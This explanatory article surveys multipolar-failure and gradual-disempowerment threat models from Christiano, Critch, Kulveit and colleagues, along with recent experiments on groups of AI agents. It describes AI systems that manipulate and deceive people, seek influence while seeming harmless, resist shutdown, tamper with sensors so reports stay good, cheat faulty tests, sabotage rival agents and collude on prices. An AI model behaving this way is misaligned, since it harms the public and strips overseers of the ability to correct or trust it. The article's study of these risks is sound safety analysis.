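# Multipolar failure and gradual disempowerment: slow AI catastrophes without a scheming AI

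## What is the "whimper" scenario, and what part does deception play in it?

In the best-known story of AI catastrophe, one powerful system outwits its makers and suddenly takes over. Multipolar failure and gradual disempowerment are names for slower catastrophes, in which people hand more and more of the economy, the government and the armed forces to AI systems because the systems work well. Eventually people can no longer change where their society is going, even though no single system seized control. "Multipolar" describes a world with several powerful actors, none of which controls the rest. An early and influential version of the slow story is *What failure looks like* (2019), an essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano on the forum LessWrong. Andrew Critch in 2021, and Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and co-authors in 2025, described related failures that they trace to competition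 and to institutions that no longer need people. Christiano calls the first part of his essay "going out with a whimper" and the second "going out with a bang".

### Alignment, its cost, and proxies

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want from them. Christiano uses a narrower definition. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he called an AI system intent-aligned when it tries to do what the people it works for want. Such a system can still make mistakes, because the definition covers only what it is trying to do. In the simplest case, called single-single alignment, one AI system is aligned with one person or organisation. Achieving this doesn't determine what happens when many such pairs compete with one another.

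Aligning a system may also take extra money, developer time and computing power, or reduce its performance. LessWrong's reference entry *Alignment Tax* calls these losses, relative to an unaligned system, the alignment tax. Nobody would have a reason to deploy the unaligned system if the tax were zero, but if alignment made a system useless, the only choice would be between unaligned AI and no AI. The entry puts the likely tax between these extremes. It credits Christiano with two responses: companies and governments can be willing to accept the tax, or researchers can reduce it until developers will accept it. Competition makes the first response harder, since a firm that accepts the tax while its rivals do not may lose customers to them.

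A proxy is something measurable that people pursue in place of what they actually want, such as fewer reported crimes instead of less crime. Administrators routinely use proxies, mostly without disastrous results. Christiano's "whimper" scenario describes what happens when the search for ways to improve these measures becomes very powerful.

### How the proxies take over

Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages on him and keep the ones that work. Trial and error is of little use for helping Bob work out whether voting for Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because no quick result shows whether the help has succeeded. The helper has to understand the matter instead. *What failure looks like* gives several similar pairs of goals, such as raising a person's wealth on paper and raising their real control over resources. Most institutions already lean towards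 the measurable goal in each pair. Machine learning increases this imbalance because it can test an enormous number of strategies against a score.

Human organisations also chase goals that are easy to measure, and Tobias Baumann asked in a comment on the essay why AI should make this worse. Christiano replied that machine learning largely consists of trying many things and doing more of what works. He granted that this describes the kind of AI he thinks most likely to cause trouble, and that advanced AI is not inherently better at measurable goals than at others. The concession matters because the first step of the story fails if AI systems turn out to be as good at vague goals as at measurable ones.

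One of Christiano's examples is law enforcement. He describes how it starts, with a police force that reduces complaints and raises people's reported sense of security, and how it ends. The stages in between are inferred here from his general argument, using an imagined city. The city lets an AI system plan patrols, handle complaints and write the police department's public messages. The system gets complaint counts and survey answers every month but no data on unreported crimes, so it learns from the complaints and does more of whatever lowers them.

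At first this works, because the easiest way to reduce burglary complaints is often to reduce burglaries. But a wider search turns up other ways to reduce complaints. Donald Hobson, another commenter, imagined a system that lengthens the crime report form, which reduces reported crime without reducing actual crime. Christiano expects the police force eventually to create a false sense of security, hide its failures, suppress complaints, and coerce and manipulate citizens. He also expects companies to end up profiting by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. He thinks investors will try to use their gains to affect the world, but their advisers will manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded.

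People notice the problem and fix it. The city shortens the form, adds a survey of crime victims and forbids the department to discourage reports. Christiano expects such fixes to work for some time. Hobson was more hopeful, arguing that a system that learns by trial and error would be caught and corrected many times before it found a trick that nobody noticed, and that each failure would make the public slower to trust the next system. He therefore expected the result to be no worse aligned than modern capitalism.

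Christiano's answer is that the repair work itself becomes too complex for people to manage. The city's automated police, courts and insurers come to depend on one another, and officials can no longer say why complaints fell in a given district, so the city buys a second AI system to audit the first. The auditor has to be trained too. The city can score it on whether its reports satisfy the council or on how few scandals come out later, but both are proxies. The auditor is therefore shaped by the same pressure as the police system, perhaps over a longer period. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a recorded talk, Christiano gives further reasons to expect people to lose track of what is happening. AI systems will be fast and numerous, and they will have seen far more data about their own domain than any person has. People who deploy an AI system today often have to understand it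 quite well, but machines are likely to take over that work too.

Much depends on this step, and two commenters doubted it. Rohin Shah thought it assumes that human reasoning stays as strong as it is now. He said capable AI could also help people reason better, and he somewhat expected the problem to go away by default. Kulveit suggested that human values may themselves be a complex combination of measurable goals and models of the world, in which case good proxies could represent them, but added that he did not know. Shah's point is stronger, but it requires a way of checking advice that does not depend on the recipient's satisfaction. An AI adviser that improves the council's reasoning has to be trained, and one of Christiano's pairs contrasts reducing a person's feeling of uncertainty with increasing their knowledge. If the only available score is whether council members feel better informed,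 the adviser has the same defect as the auditor.

Suppose a candidate for mayor now promises to regain control of the police. Every figure the candidate can find shows a safe and contented city, and the messages that lowered complaints about burglary also lower complaints about the police. Each system scores worse when a scandal breaks, so training has already strengthened whatever habits keep scandals from breaking, and no system has to plot against the candidate. More generally, Christiano writes, "the collective optimization of millions of optimizers pursuing simple goals" comes to oppose any large repair. Some countries may slow down, he writes, but they fall behind economically and militarily, which is an alignment tax at the scale of a state. Meanwhile, people get richer for a while. Educated observers can argue in good faith that the machines' purposes are no worse than those of shareholders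 or corrupt officials, and there may never be a time when most people agree that things have gone wrong.

One commenter, Zvi, asked whether the scenario was a forecast or a description of current events. The question is fair because the early stages look just like ordinary bad administration, which makes the scenario hard to test.

### The bang

In the second part of the essay, some systems seek influence for its own sake or for later use. Training searches over a huge number of policies, or ways of turning inputs into actions, and keeps those that score well. A policy that wanted influence would score well too, because doing the job is a good way to gain influence. *What failure looks like* doesn't estimate how often training would find such a policy. One reason for worry is that many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, while the intended goal is a narrow target. However,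 training modifies successful policies bit by bit, so a system might settle into roughly the right behaviour before it is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. Overall, Christiano finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default. Testing for it is hard because, if a test rewards systems for seeming nice, seeming nice becomes the best way to gain influence.

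For a long time these systems are useful and look harmless. There are isolated failures: an automated company disappears with the money, or a law enforcement system starts seizing resources and defends itself when officials try to shut it down. If officials handle these well, they may never see a medium-sized failure that would warn them of a larger one. Eventually society depends so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together. From then on the influence-seeking systems have more to gain from a breakdown than from good behaviour, and a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack could start a cascade of failures. Afterwards the systems are still there, and people probably cannot get rid of them. In a quieter version there is no visible catastrophe, and military leaders discover one day that no person or machine carries out their orders.

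Richard Ngo objected that the systems with the most influence would also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they should police each other. Wei Dai answered that in China's warlord era, many military commanders broke away at around the same time without especially strong coordination. Ngo remained unsure. He later reread the essay and became less confident in the scenario, because the essay gives no way to tell a recoverable shock from an irrecoverable one. For instance, it leaves unclear whether the systems would need to control armies or whether controlling basic infrastructure would be enough.

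Christiano expects the two parts to interact. The whimper leaves people in a world they no longer understand, dependent on systems they cannot easily replace, and the bang can then turn a gradual loss of control into a complete one. He also sees no sharp distinction between a proxy that has broken down and a system that was never pursuing the proxy, and the police system that seizes resources could be an example of either.

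### Deception without a hidden goal

Deception is part of the whimper scenario. In Christiano's summary, human reasoning loses to "sophisticated, systematized manipulation and deception" that keeps improving through trial and error. But the scenario does not require deceptive alignment, in which an AI behaves well in training and testing so that it can pursue a different, hidden goal later.

Steven Byrnes's *Deceptive AI ≠ Deceptively-aligned AI* (2024) distinguishes deception from deceptive alignment. An AI is deceptive if it knowingly gives a person false or misleading information, for whatever reason. To be deceptively aligned, it must understand its own situation, want something its trainers did not intend, and produce good-looking outputs so that training leaves that goal unchanged or the trainers deploy it. Byrnes imagines an AI whose training rewards it whenever the balance of a real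 bank account goes up. A capable enough version would start sending strangers fraudulent emails. This would be deception, but the system would be doing exactly what its reward encouraged, and it would not need to know that it is an AI in training.

The reassuring messages of the imagined police department belong in the same category as those emails. The whimper may not even require a system to deceive knowingly, since a message that discourages people from reporting burglaries does the same damage whether or not the system knows it is misleading them. Byrnes points out that training on human judgments encourages a system to tell the judge what the judge wants to hear, and was unsure whether the language models of early 2024 did this knowingly.

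Language models reliably learned manipulative and deceptive tactics of this kind in an experiment by Williams and Carroll (2024), *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained the models by reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users, a stand-in for the thumbs-up that real users give. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to such tactics, training on feedback alone led the models to identify those users and behave properly with everyone else, which makes the manipulation harder to detect with spot checks. The experiment reproduces the first two steps of Christiano's argument on a small scale, with approval as the proxy and the user's interest as what training neglected. Because the users were simulated, it cannot show how common this behaviour is in commercial products.

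So a low estimate of the probability of deceptive alignment is a good reason to worry less about the bang, but not, by itself, about the whimper. Byrnes cites estimates of under 1% from a writer called DavidW and roughly 25% from Joe Carlsmith, as well as Evan Hubinger's argument that deceptive alignment is likely.

Christiano later drew this distinction less sharply. In a remark that a commenter quotes under the 2019 essay, he treats the catastrophic versions of "you get what you measure" as a form of misaligned power-seeking, and calls power-seeking the main way the problem gets locked in. If that is right, bad proxies alone would leave a society badly run but still repairable, and something else has to prevent the repair. Power-seeking still doesn't require a hidden goal, since a system can hold on to influence merely because influence keeps its score up.

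### Shulman's objection

Carl Shulman thought the essay's language was too gentle. In the comments, Shulman wrote that phrases about losing influence lead readers to believe that no robot armies seize control of the world. Shulman argued that AI systems with bad proxies or a drive for influence would in fact end up controlling or creating the military power, and would use it to dispossess humanity. As evidence of the misreading, Shulman cited a Vox article by Dylan Matthews, who had taken the first scenario to be about human irrelevance.

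Christiano accepted much of this, agreeing that the essay had miscommunicated the end state and that "lots of obvious destruction" was an understatement. But he did not think robot armies were a short-term concern in the whimper scenario. He argued that developers could probably train systems to take actions that lead to videos people rate as acceptable, and that such systems would avoid killing anyone, at least for a long time. Shulman replied that Christiano had elsewhere described how this method fails when the AI tampers with the camera. Christiano answered that most routes to tampering pass through stages with hints of corruption, which a weaker AI could recognise and penalise. He expected this defence to break down eventually, but only at a late stage.

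The exchange also changed the timescale. Christiano conceded that Part I is misleading about pace, since he expects AI capable of catastrophe to arrive only shortly before technology accelerates explosively. The interval between people losing the ability to steer and an outright takeover might be about a year. The scenario he thought likely is therefore much shorter than decades of gradual decline, and it gives the imagined city little time for its cycles of complaint and repair. Shulman doubted that the middle stage would last at all. He expected that people who had fairly well aligned AI would immediately use it to build better aligned AI and to reverse damage such as manipulative click-chasing, while people who had lost the power to do so would go on to lose nearly everything.

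Christiano offered both parts as a picture of what happens "if we fail to solve intent alignment". In the imagined city, each system was trying to do well on a score, not to do what the citizens or even the police chief wanted. The obvious remedy is to build systems that do try to do what people want. If engineers managed this, at an alignment tax low enough for every company, ministry and police force to adopt AI that served it faithfully, would people keep control of the society those organisations make up together?

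## How could AI systems that obey their owners still push humans out?

Andrew Critch thought that people could lose control even if AI systems obeyed their owners. Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) tells several stories in which AI leads to human extinction although no single person, company or machine is the cause. Critch attributes the extinction in each story to a "robust agent-agnostic process" (RAAP), which tends towards the same outcome whichever agents carry out its steps.

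Critch's everyday example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because the people at the front can swap places with those at the back and the group still arrives. Critch adds that the easiest way to keep one person away from the restaurant may be to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere. He suspects that, similarly, aligning or shutting down one AI system or company may not change the outcome, and may even be harder than changing the structure around it. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, wrote in a comment that roles, such as producer and consumer, explain these outcomes better than particular agents do, so an analyst would look at monopolies, unions and regulatory capture before the actions of any one firm.

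### The Production Web

The main story begins with software that reads a company's cash flows and internal messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find it can do nearly all their work, including settling conflicts between staff. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so it spreads through almost every industry. The most automated companies, in fields such as construction, materials and utilities, trade more and more with one another, until together they can run without outside input. Critch calls this network the production web. One of its companies then builds an engineering assistant that can upgrade the management software, and within a few years most of the web's human workers have left with generous retirement packages.

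Each company now roughly maximises production in its sector, and goods are plentiful and very cheap. Human banks are too slow for the companies' deals, so the companies switch to digital currencies, which leaves auditors without a useful paper trail. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". The courts can't help, because antitrust cases depend on harm to consumers and consumers are doing well. By the time people agree that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, they depend on the companies for basic needs and the facilities are well defended. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and the machines don't, gradually run out.

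Critch then gives two variations that end the same way as the first version. In version 1b the first product is a coding assistant, so engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In version 1c the banks keep up by automating themselves, and governments demand regular reports on what the companies spend and why. But some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies, their economies boom, and stricter countries either follow or lose importance. When citizens ask for a shutdown, governments find no way to do it short of civil war. The web becomes independent as long as human institutions eventually fall behind, whichever falls behind first.

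The three versions end the same way because Critch wrote them that way. They show what a RAAP would be, but the case that one exists depends on the force that is supposed to keep events on the same course.

### Competition as a control loop

Critch says competitive pressure pushes the economy toward automation. He compares it to a control loop, which corrects deviations the way a thermostat corrects a room's temperature. A firm that keeps its slower human managers loses business to firms that replace them with AI, so the economy returns to automating whatever individual firms decide.

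Critch draws two kinds of remedy from this. The first targets the agents, by making sure they all strongly prefer not to marginalise or kill people. The second targets the process, by lowering competitive pressure to a tolerable level and introducing more cooperative ways for companies and countries to deal with one another. He considers both valuable and arguably necessary, though he admits that nobody has worked out what a tolerable level would be. Gilbert thought the most likely route to disaster was a kind of market failure that might require new grounds for antitrust action against AI firms.

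The loop works only if slow firms lose. A reviewer who admired Critch's post doubted this part, because large firms can stay inefficient for a long time and customers can turn against automation. The reviewer expected that more work on the stories could address most of these factors.

Critch also tells faster stories. In Flash War, two countries deter each other with threats of annihilation, and a faulty warning system starts a war, either by triggering automatic retaliation or by advising people to retaliate. In version 1d of the Production Web, automated organisations that make deals in a digital currency take over much of the economy within about a year. They run anonymous news sites that publish flattering stories about the organisations, give homeowners cars and yachts to discourage opposition, and send armed drones to some heads of state. This version is a weak example of AI that merely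 obeys, because the organisations deliberately manipulate the public.

Critch's list of forerunners to his idea includes Scott Alexander's "ascended economy" (a network of companies that runs without humans) and work on AI companies racing to the bottom on safety. It doesn't include Christiano's 2019 essay, so the influence people now trace from that essay to Critch's idea is partly a later interpretation. But Critch's post reminded Christiano to publish a story he had written a few months earlier, *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), and he called the two similar in many ways.

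### Is the AI in the story aligned?

In the comments under Critch's post, Christiano objected that the story describes misaligned AI. He asked why a company would maximise production for its own sake if its AI systems were trying to do what its shareholders want. He argued that an aligned company would also automate, join the web and produce as efficiently as it could, but it would still hand the proceeds to its shareholders, and it would work to secure food and oxygen if they were running out. An aligned chief executive would also tell the board where things were heading. Christiano argued that competition can explain why firms produce and invest so much, but not what a society does with the results. Another commenter, Vanessa Kosoy, agreed that the systems were misaligned in the ordinary sense, and added that if each AI were aligned with its own user, people could ask those systems to design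 better ways of cooperating.

Critch replied by describing how a board might lose control without any system turning against it. At first the automated chief executive meets regularly with the board, which keeps its decisions closer to what the board wants. When the board notices that the meetings slow the company down, it tells the system to act without them. The system may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less well, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement. Critch mentions antitrust law as one obstacle. This complicates Gilbert's remedy, because the law that could break up the web also makes it harder for rivals to agree to slow down.

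Christiano wasn't persuaded. He considered it a central case of misalignment when a system keeps the board satisfied from day to day while drifting away from what the board really wants, or when it behaves well only while someone can check it. He thought this would happen if companies put today's machine learning in charge without making any progress on alignment.

Critch and Christiano disagree partly about what "aligned" means. Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree, and his automated chief executive is "highly aligned" in the sense that it follows its instructions. Christiano was also willing to speak of degrees, but he thought this system was clearly misaligned. By the definition of intent alignment he uses, he is right about the end of the story, because no shareholder wants to run out of oxygen. The earlier stage is harder to classify, because a system that warns its board about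 the downsides of speed and then does as it is told has not acted against the board.

Obedient AI could still cause a disaster in at least two ways that his objection doesn't rule out. First, the owners may want something that harms everyone else. Critch's post quotes an example from Katja Grace, in which Bob knowingly accepts a deal that gives him a great business and gives AI the future. In the comments, Critch imagined a subculture that cares more about efficient business than about human survival, and whose AI serves it faithfully. Second, even an intent-aligned system can make a disastrous mistake. One commenter rewrote Flash War so that the military AI systems sincerely advise their governments to make hair-trigger threats, because they are bad at bargaining and don't know it. Shulman found it implausible that governments would irreversibly hand over such decisions to systems that couldn't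 forecast the danger. The commenter answered that leaders might trust the systems on war because the systems had done well at other things.

### What does it cost to protect people?

Critch argued that organisations whose only aim is to acquire more resources tend to outcompete organisations that also care about things like people having good relationships with their children. Christiano replied that they would win very slowly, and gave an example about saving. The example can be checked with a simple model in which everyone's wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share of income they save. If the average saving rate is *a* and the whole economy grows *G*-fold, someone who saves at rate *s* ends up with *G*^(*s*/*a* − 1) times their original share of total wealth.

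If the average saving rate is 99% and the economy grows 10,000-fold, someone who saves 95% keeps about 69% of their original share of total wealth. Christiano's rough figure, a fall of "about half", therefore slightly understated his own case. Someone who saves 90% keeps about 43%. Someone who saves 50% keeps only about 1%, although their wealth still grows about a hundredfold. The objection is therefore only as strong as the claim that protecting people is cheap. Christiano thought it was, because keeping people safe at their current standard of living would take very little of such an economy. He added that taxes already move far more than this from high savers to low savers.

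Critch agreed that supporting people would take few resources in the long run, but he disagreed about the early period, when small advantages could add up before regulators noticed them. In his story, the boards give up time for checking decisions, which suggests one reason the burden might be greater early on. In the same model, a company whose checks cut its growth rate to half the average also ends up with 1% of its original share. Supervising machines could put a company at a large disadvantage even if feeding and housing people took very few resources.

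They also disagreed about why the pure power-seekers would get ahead. Critch drew on Wei Dai's suggestion that groups with uniform values can coordinate better than groups with mixed ones. He thought the production-minded parts of rival cultures might cooperate better than the cultures as a whole. Christiano asked for a concrete case and pointed out that an American manufacturer that freely shared its methods with Chinese manufacturers would lose money, so competition should weed out that kind of cooperation. Critch answered that two monopolies might charge each other less if both gained, but this doesn't explain why they would bargain better than their governments, and the two didn't resolve the question.

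Critch also objected to treating a nearly aligned system as a perfectly aligned one, because small errors compound: 1 multiplied by itself a million times is still 1, while 0.9999^(10^6) is practically zero. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that errors multiply and that nobody corrects them. Suppose each step loses 0.01% of the remaining alignment and people then repair 1% of the total shortfall. Alignment settles at about 99%, however many steps follow. If they repair only 0.01% of the shortfall each time, it settles at about half. So the rate of correction matters far more than the number of steps. A board that cancels its meetings lowers that rate, while an AI that helped its owners find its errors would raise it. Critch considered whether a nearly aligned system might move itself towards full alignment in this way, but doubted that this would work for a system that started very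 far from it.

In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah found both stories plausible because they combine poor alignment with poor coordination. He thought that largely fixing either problem would make them implausible. Critch agreed. *Another (outer) alignment failure story* shows both problems. Christiano says that every machine in it is misaligned. As in the whimper scenario, people keep adding checks until they can no longer follow them. At one point they could still shut everything down, but they would become militarily irrelevant unless China did the same. Eventually the machines take over the sensors, so the reports stay good whatever happens to people. An agreement with China would have given people time to find the fault, and honest machines would have reported it.

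Shah and Christiano thought most technical researchers should work on alignment, while Critch wanted more of them to study bargaining and cooperation. Critch put the chance of extinction this century through a race to the bottom between cultures at 10% or more, against about 3% for a takeover by a single power. These were personal estimates, and he said both had fallen considerably over the previous three years.

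### Experiments with groups of AI agents

Researchers can now test parts of this argument on groups of AI agents, although no experiment has come close to testing whether such groups displace people. They can test, for example, whether a system that behaves well alone also behaves well in a group. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by cheating, and told them not to cheat. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of those who saw that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work. In a separate experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them also cheated.

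The experiments tested cheating on tasks, not the displacement of people, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. Results also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The agents that did cheat disobeyed a direct instruction, so the results are better evidence for Christiano's view that the individual systems are at fault than for a failure among obedient systems. The results do suggest that developers can't measure the fault by testing each system alone.

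Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) comes closer to Critch's idea, because the conflict it describes began with agents following their instructions. The company told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The agents assumed the others were deliberately obstructing them, and began to lock each other out and kill each other's processes. Older models usually ended the conflict by force or never settled it. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce, which gives some support to Kosoy's hope that capable systems can work out how to cooperate. In some of those runs the agents agreed to hold a contest between the languages, and the losers cooperated by giving up the task their users had set them.

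In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents told to maximise profit for competing sellers matched each other's prices to the penny, even without a private channel. Each agent served its owner well, but customers would have paid higher prices.

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) came close to directly testing whether an outcome is agent-agnostic. Five AI-run firms sold the same product for a simulated year, and each customer bought from the cheapest firm they could see. When customers compared three firms, 87% of the firms run by Gemini 3 Flash undercut one another into bankruptcy, while none run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 went bankrupt. When customers compared all five, more than 65% of firms went bankrupt with every model, even after the researchers told all the firms never to sell below cost. Stronger competition outweighed the differences between the agents, as Critch would predict.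 However, the simulation was small, with three runs per setting, and the harm fell on the firms rather than their customers.

Competition can also change the agents themselves. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models on the sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts that simulated audiences preferred. Harmful content increased in nine of ten comparisons, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. Some increases were small in absolute terms. For example, one 14% rise in misleading sales pitches was an increase from 2.3% of pitches to 2.6%.

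The least scrupulous agents may not always win. In *MemeEconomy* (2026), Sakib, Haque and colleagues had agents choose internet memes to post for a simulated audience. When the agents' survival depended on their earnings, all ten models chose harmful memes more often, by about 15 percentage points on average. Yet in tournaments the more ethical agents finished higher overall. The researchers had set the rewards, including a 30% chance that moderators would remove a harmful meme, so the result might not hold in a market with weaker moderation. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), agents answered arithmetic questions, and new agents with altered copies of successful agents' instructions replaced those that went bankrupt. Markets that rewarded accuracy produced different kinds of agent from markets that rewarded short answers. Changing the rules changed which agents survived,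 which gives some support to Critch's second remedy.

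## Why might economies, states and cultures stop serving people?

In Critch's story, boards lose control because rivals force them to speed up. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe the same pressure and explain why giving way to it could be so dangerous. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because they can't run without people, and that if AI removes that need, people will lose much of their influence over these systems. A shorter version, *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), appeared at ICML, a leading machine learning conference.

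"Gradual Disempowerment" uses the term "alignment" for societies as well as for AI systems. Societal alignment is the degree to which an economy, culture or state produces what people want. People maintain it deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. They also maintain it without trying, because a government that wants tax revenue needs citizens who are fit to work. The paper argues that this second kind of influence matters more, and that people overlook it because no society has ever gone without it. AI could weaken both kinds, since a strike achieves little when machines can do the strikers' jobs. Where a system already rewards harming people, AI may also pursue that reward more efficiently.

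That last point is closest to Christiano's argument about proxies, which Kulveit and colleagues quote as related work. They say he considers sudden disempowerment unlikely, a view that fits his "whimper" scenario better than his "bang". They also say their own scenario matches one of the risks in a 2023 paper by Critch and Stuart Russell, which retells the production web. And they quote Critch's 2024 estimate of a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result. He had been much less pessimistic in 2021.

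Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who commented on the paper, thought its story differs in an important way from the proxy story. One difference is the cause of the harm. Christiano's police system has the wrong aim from the start because it optimizes for complaint counts. Better crime statistics wouldn't solve the problem in the 2025 account, where a police system could do exactly what the government orders and residents could still suffer because the government no longer needs their taxes or their service as officers.

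### The economy

Labour has received about 60% of US gross domestic product (GDP) for over a century, according to Kulveit and colleagues, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. So people do most of the producing and most of the buying. In their example, farmers, drivers and baristas supply a cup of coffee mainly to earn a living, and customers can pay for it mainly because they have jobs too. If AI does the work, people lose their wages. Unless other income replaces those wages, people buy less, and firms have less reason to make what people want.

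Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and people could move into others. A calculator does the arithmetic, but someone still has to decide what to calculate. An AI that could also make that decision would leave displaced workers with fewer kinds of work to move into.

"Gradual Disempowerment" lists four pressures to adopt such AI. The first is the competition between firms that Critch described. The second is scale, since training a human expert takes years while copying an AI system takes only computing power. The third is regulation. Employers must pay people a minimum wage and social security contributions and follow safety rules, but they have few such obligations when they use AI. The fourth is anticipation, which has an effect before the AI is ready. If students and firms expect AI to take over translation, for example, they stop investing in human translators, and the resulting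 shortage makes AI more necessary.

By 2026 AI was common in US workplaces but took up little working time. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reported that 45.2% of employed adults used it for their jobs in May, up from 40.7% six months earlier. This use took up 6.3% of total working hours and saved an estimated 2.2%. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reported a third-quarter Gallup survey in which 16% of employees said they used AI at work daily. Surveys of workers can miss jobs that AI has taken over completely.

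Labour's share of US income has fallen a long way, though mostly for reasons other than AI. It was 63.9% in early 2000, according to Popular Information's *A New Low for American Workers*. By the third quarter of 2026 it was 53.0%, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). This series leaves out farms, government and non-profit organisations, so its level isn't directly comparable with the paper's 60%. On a broader Commerce Department measure, workers received 49.6% of national income in the same quarter. That put 2026 on track to be the only year since 1929 in which they received less than half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026).

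These figures cast doubt on whether labour's share is naturally stable. But they are weak evidence that AI is displacing people, because the decline began decades before generative AI, and GDN Online attributed it to forces such as weaker unions and globalisation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also found that hours worked rose 0.2% over the year and real hourly pay rose 1.0%, although output per hour rose 2.1%. Rising pay is only mildly reassuring, because in a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages grow during the early stages of automation and collapse before it is complete.

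### States

Governments depend on people to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers and police. Kulveit and colleagues draw on Charles Tilly's argument that this dependence pushed states to become more responsive to their citizens. States that needed skilled workers had a reason to build schools, and those that needed willing soldiers had a reason to extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd.

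AI could weaken each of these ties. If most tax revenue came from AI companies, a government would lose little by neglecting its citizens' education. Automated security forces wouldn't refuse orders out of conscience, and AI surveillance could let a government stop protests before they grew. Governments would also have ordinary reasons to automate, such as keeping up with rival armies, cutting administrative costs and reducing corruption.

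The closest existing parallel is the rentier state, whose government lives largely on revenue such as oil money instead of taxes on its people. Citizens who pay little tax take less part in politics, and the government can use the oil money to keep the loyalty of the elite and the army. The comparison is imperfect. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so outside revenue doesn't by itself make a government stop responding to its citizens. On the other hand, a rentier state still needs soldiers and police who could disobey it, and a fully automated state might not.

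David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist and co-author of the paper, described another danger in a 2025 podcast interview with Robert Wiblin. Governments can tolerate protest today partly because most people have jobs and can't block roads all day. Duvenaud expects that governments would restrict protest to avoid collapse if 30% or 40% of the population had nothing but free time. They would also have less reason to let people move freely, since nobody would need to get to work. His argument is less convincing if the automated economy is rich enough to meet the protesters' demands cheaply.

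### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as evolving, with beliefs, customs and stories spreading when people copy them. Some, such as a good recipe, help the people who hold them, while others exploit human weaknesses as a parasite exploits its host. Until now both kinds have needed living people to carry them, so ideas that ruined their communities tended to die out too. The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, relied on converts to replace each generation and have almost disappeared.

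AI that creates and passes on ideas could remove this limit. It could keep spreading a doctrine hostile to human life even after that doctrine had destroyed its human followers. The paper gives an early, mostly harmless example in "Sydney", the moody and sometimes manipulative character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in 2023. Users posted their conversations with Sydney online, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in other companies' systems. AI could also speed up cultural change by testing many versions of a message. Societies took years to learn to recognise spam and online radicalisation, and they might have much less time to learn about whatever comes next.

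Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, agreed that this old limit would disappear, but thought people could still shape culture as its customers, because those with money would choose things that helped them flourish and others would copy them. In a comment, Kulveit replied that culture determines much of what customers want. He pointed out that anonymous social media accounts whose owners have almost no money already influence what some very rich people think.

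Another commenter was more hopeful, arguing that if AI makes content so good that extra money barely improves it, groups that favour human control could compete with only 1% of the funding. People might then prefer their message. Nobody knows whether persuasion has such a limit.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

In relative disempowerment, people lose their share of influence while living well. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists can now make more elaborate work and reach a wider audience, although the cultures remain marginal within modern states. Under an automated government, citizens might have less crime and better services while their votes changed very little. The researchers regard even this as an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards its own ends.

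In absolute disempowerment, people can't secure even their basic needs. AI-run businesses might outbid them for land and energy, making food and housing unaffordable even while entertainment is almost free. Duvenaud thinks a long comfortable period could come first, with the danger arriving once the economy has doubled enough times to make some basic resource scarce. Using an acre of land for one family might then seem wasteful when the same acre could support millions of digital minds.

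Getting from the first condition to the second requires the further assumption that people couldn't hold on to even a small protected part of a huge economy. Christiano's earlier argument that protecting people would be cheap applies here, but by that stage their protection would depend less on its cost than on whether anyone with power still wanted to pay for it.

### Can one system rescue another?

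Kulveit and colleagues argue that fixing one system can damage another. For example, the state could make up for lost wages by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. The government now depends on its taxpayers, but citizens would then depend on the government, which would gain power over them just as it lost its old reasons to listen to them. They expect similar trouble elsewhere. A state that protected its citizens from harmful AI content would gain control over what they read, while a state that gave voters more power would be more exposed to whatever had shaped their opinions. Companies can also use their profits to influence politics and culture, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

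This shows only that a rescue can fail. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the paper considers only feedback that makes matters worse and neglects conflict and organised resistance. Davidson suggests making people less dependent on the state by giving everyone money from taxes on AI and requiring them to invest it and live on the returns. Nobody would then have to rely on a new payment each year.

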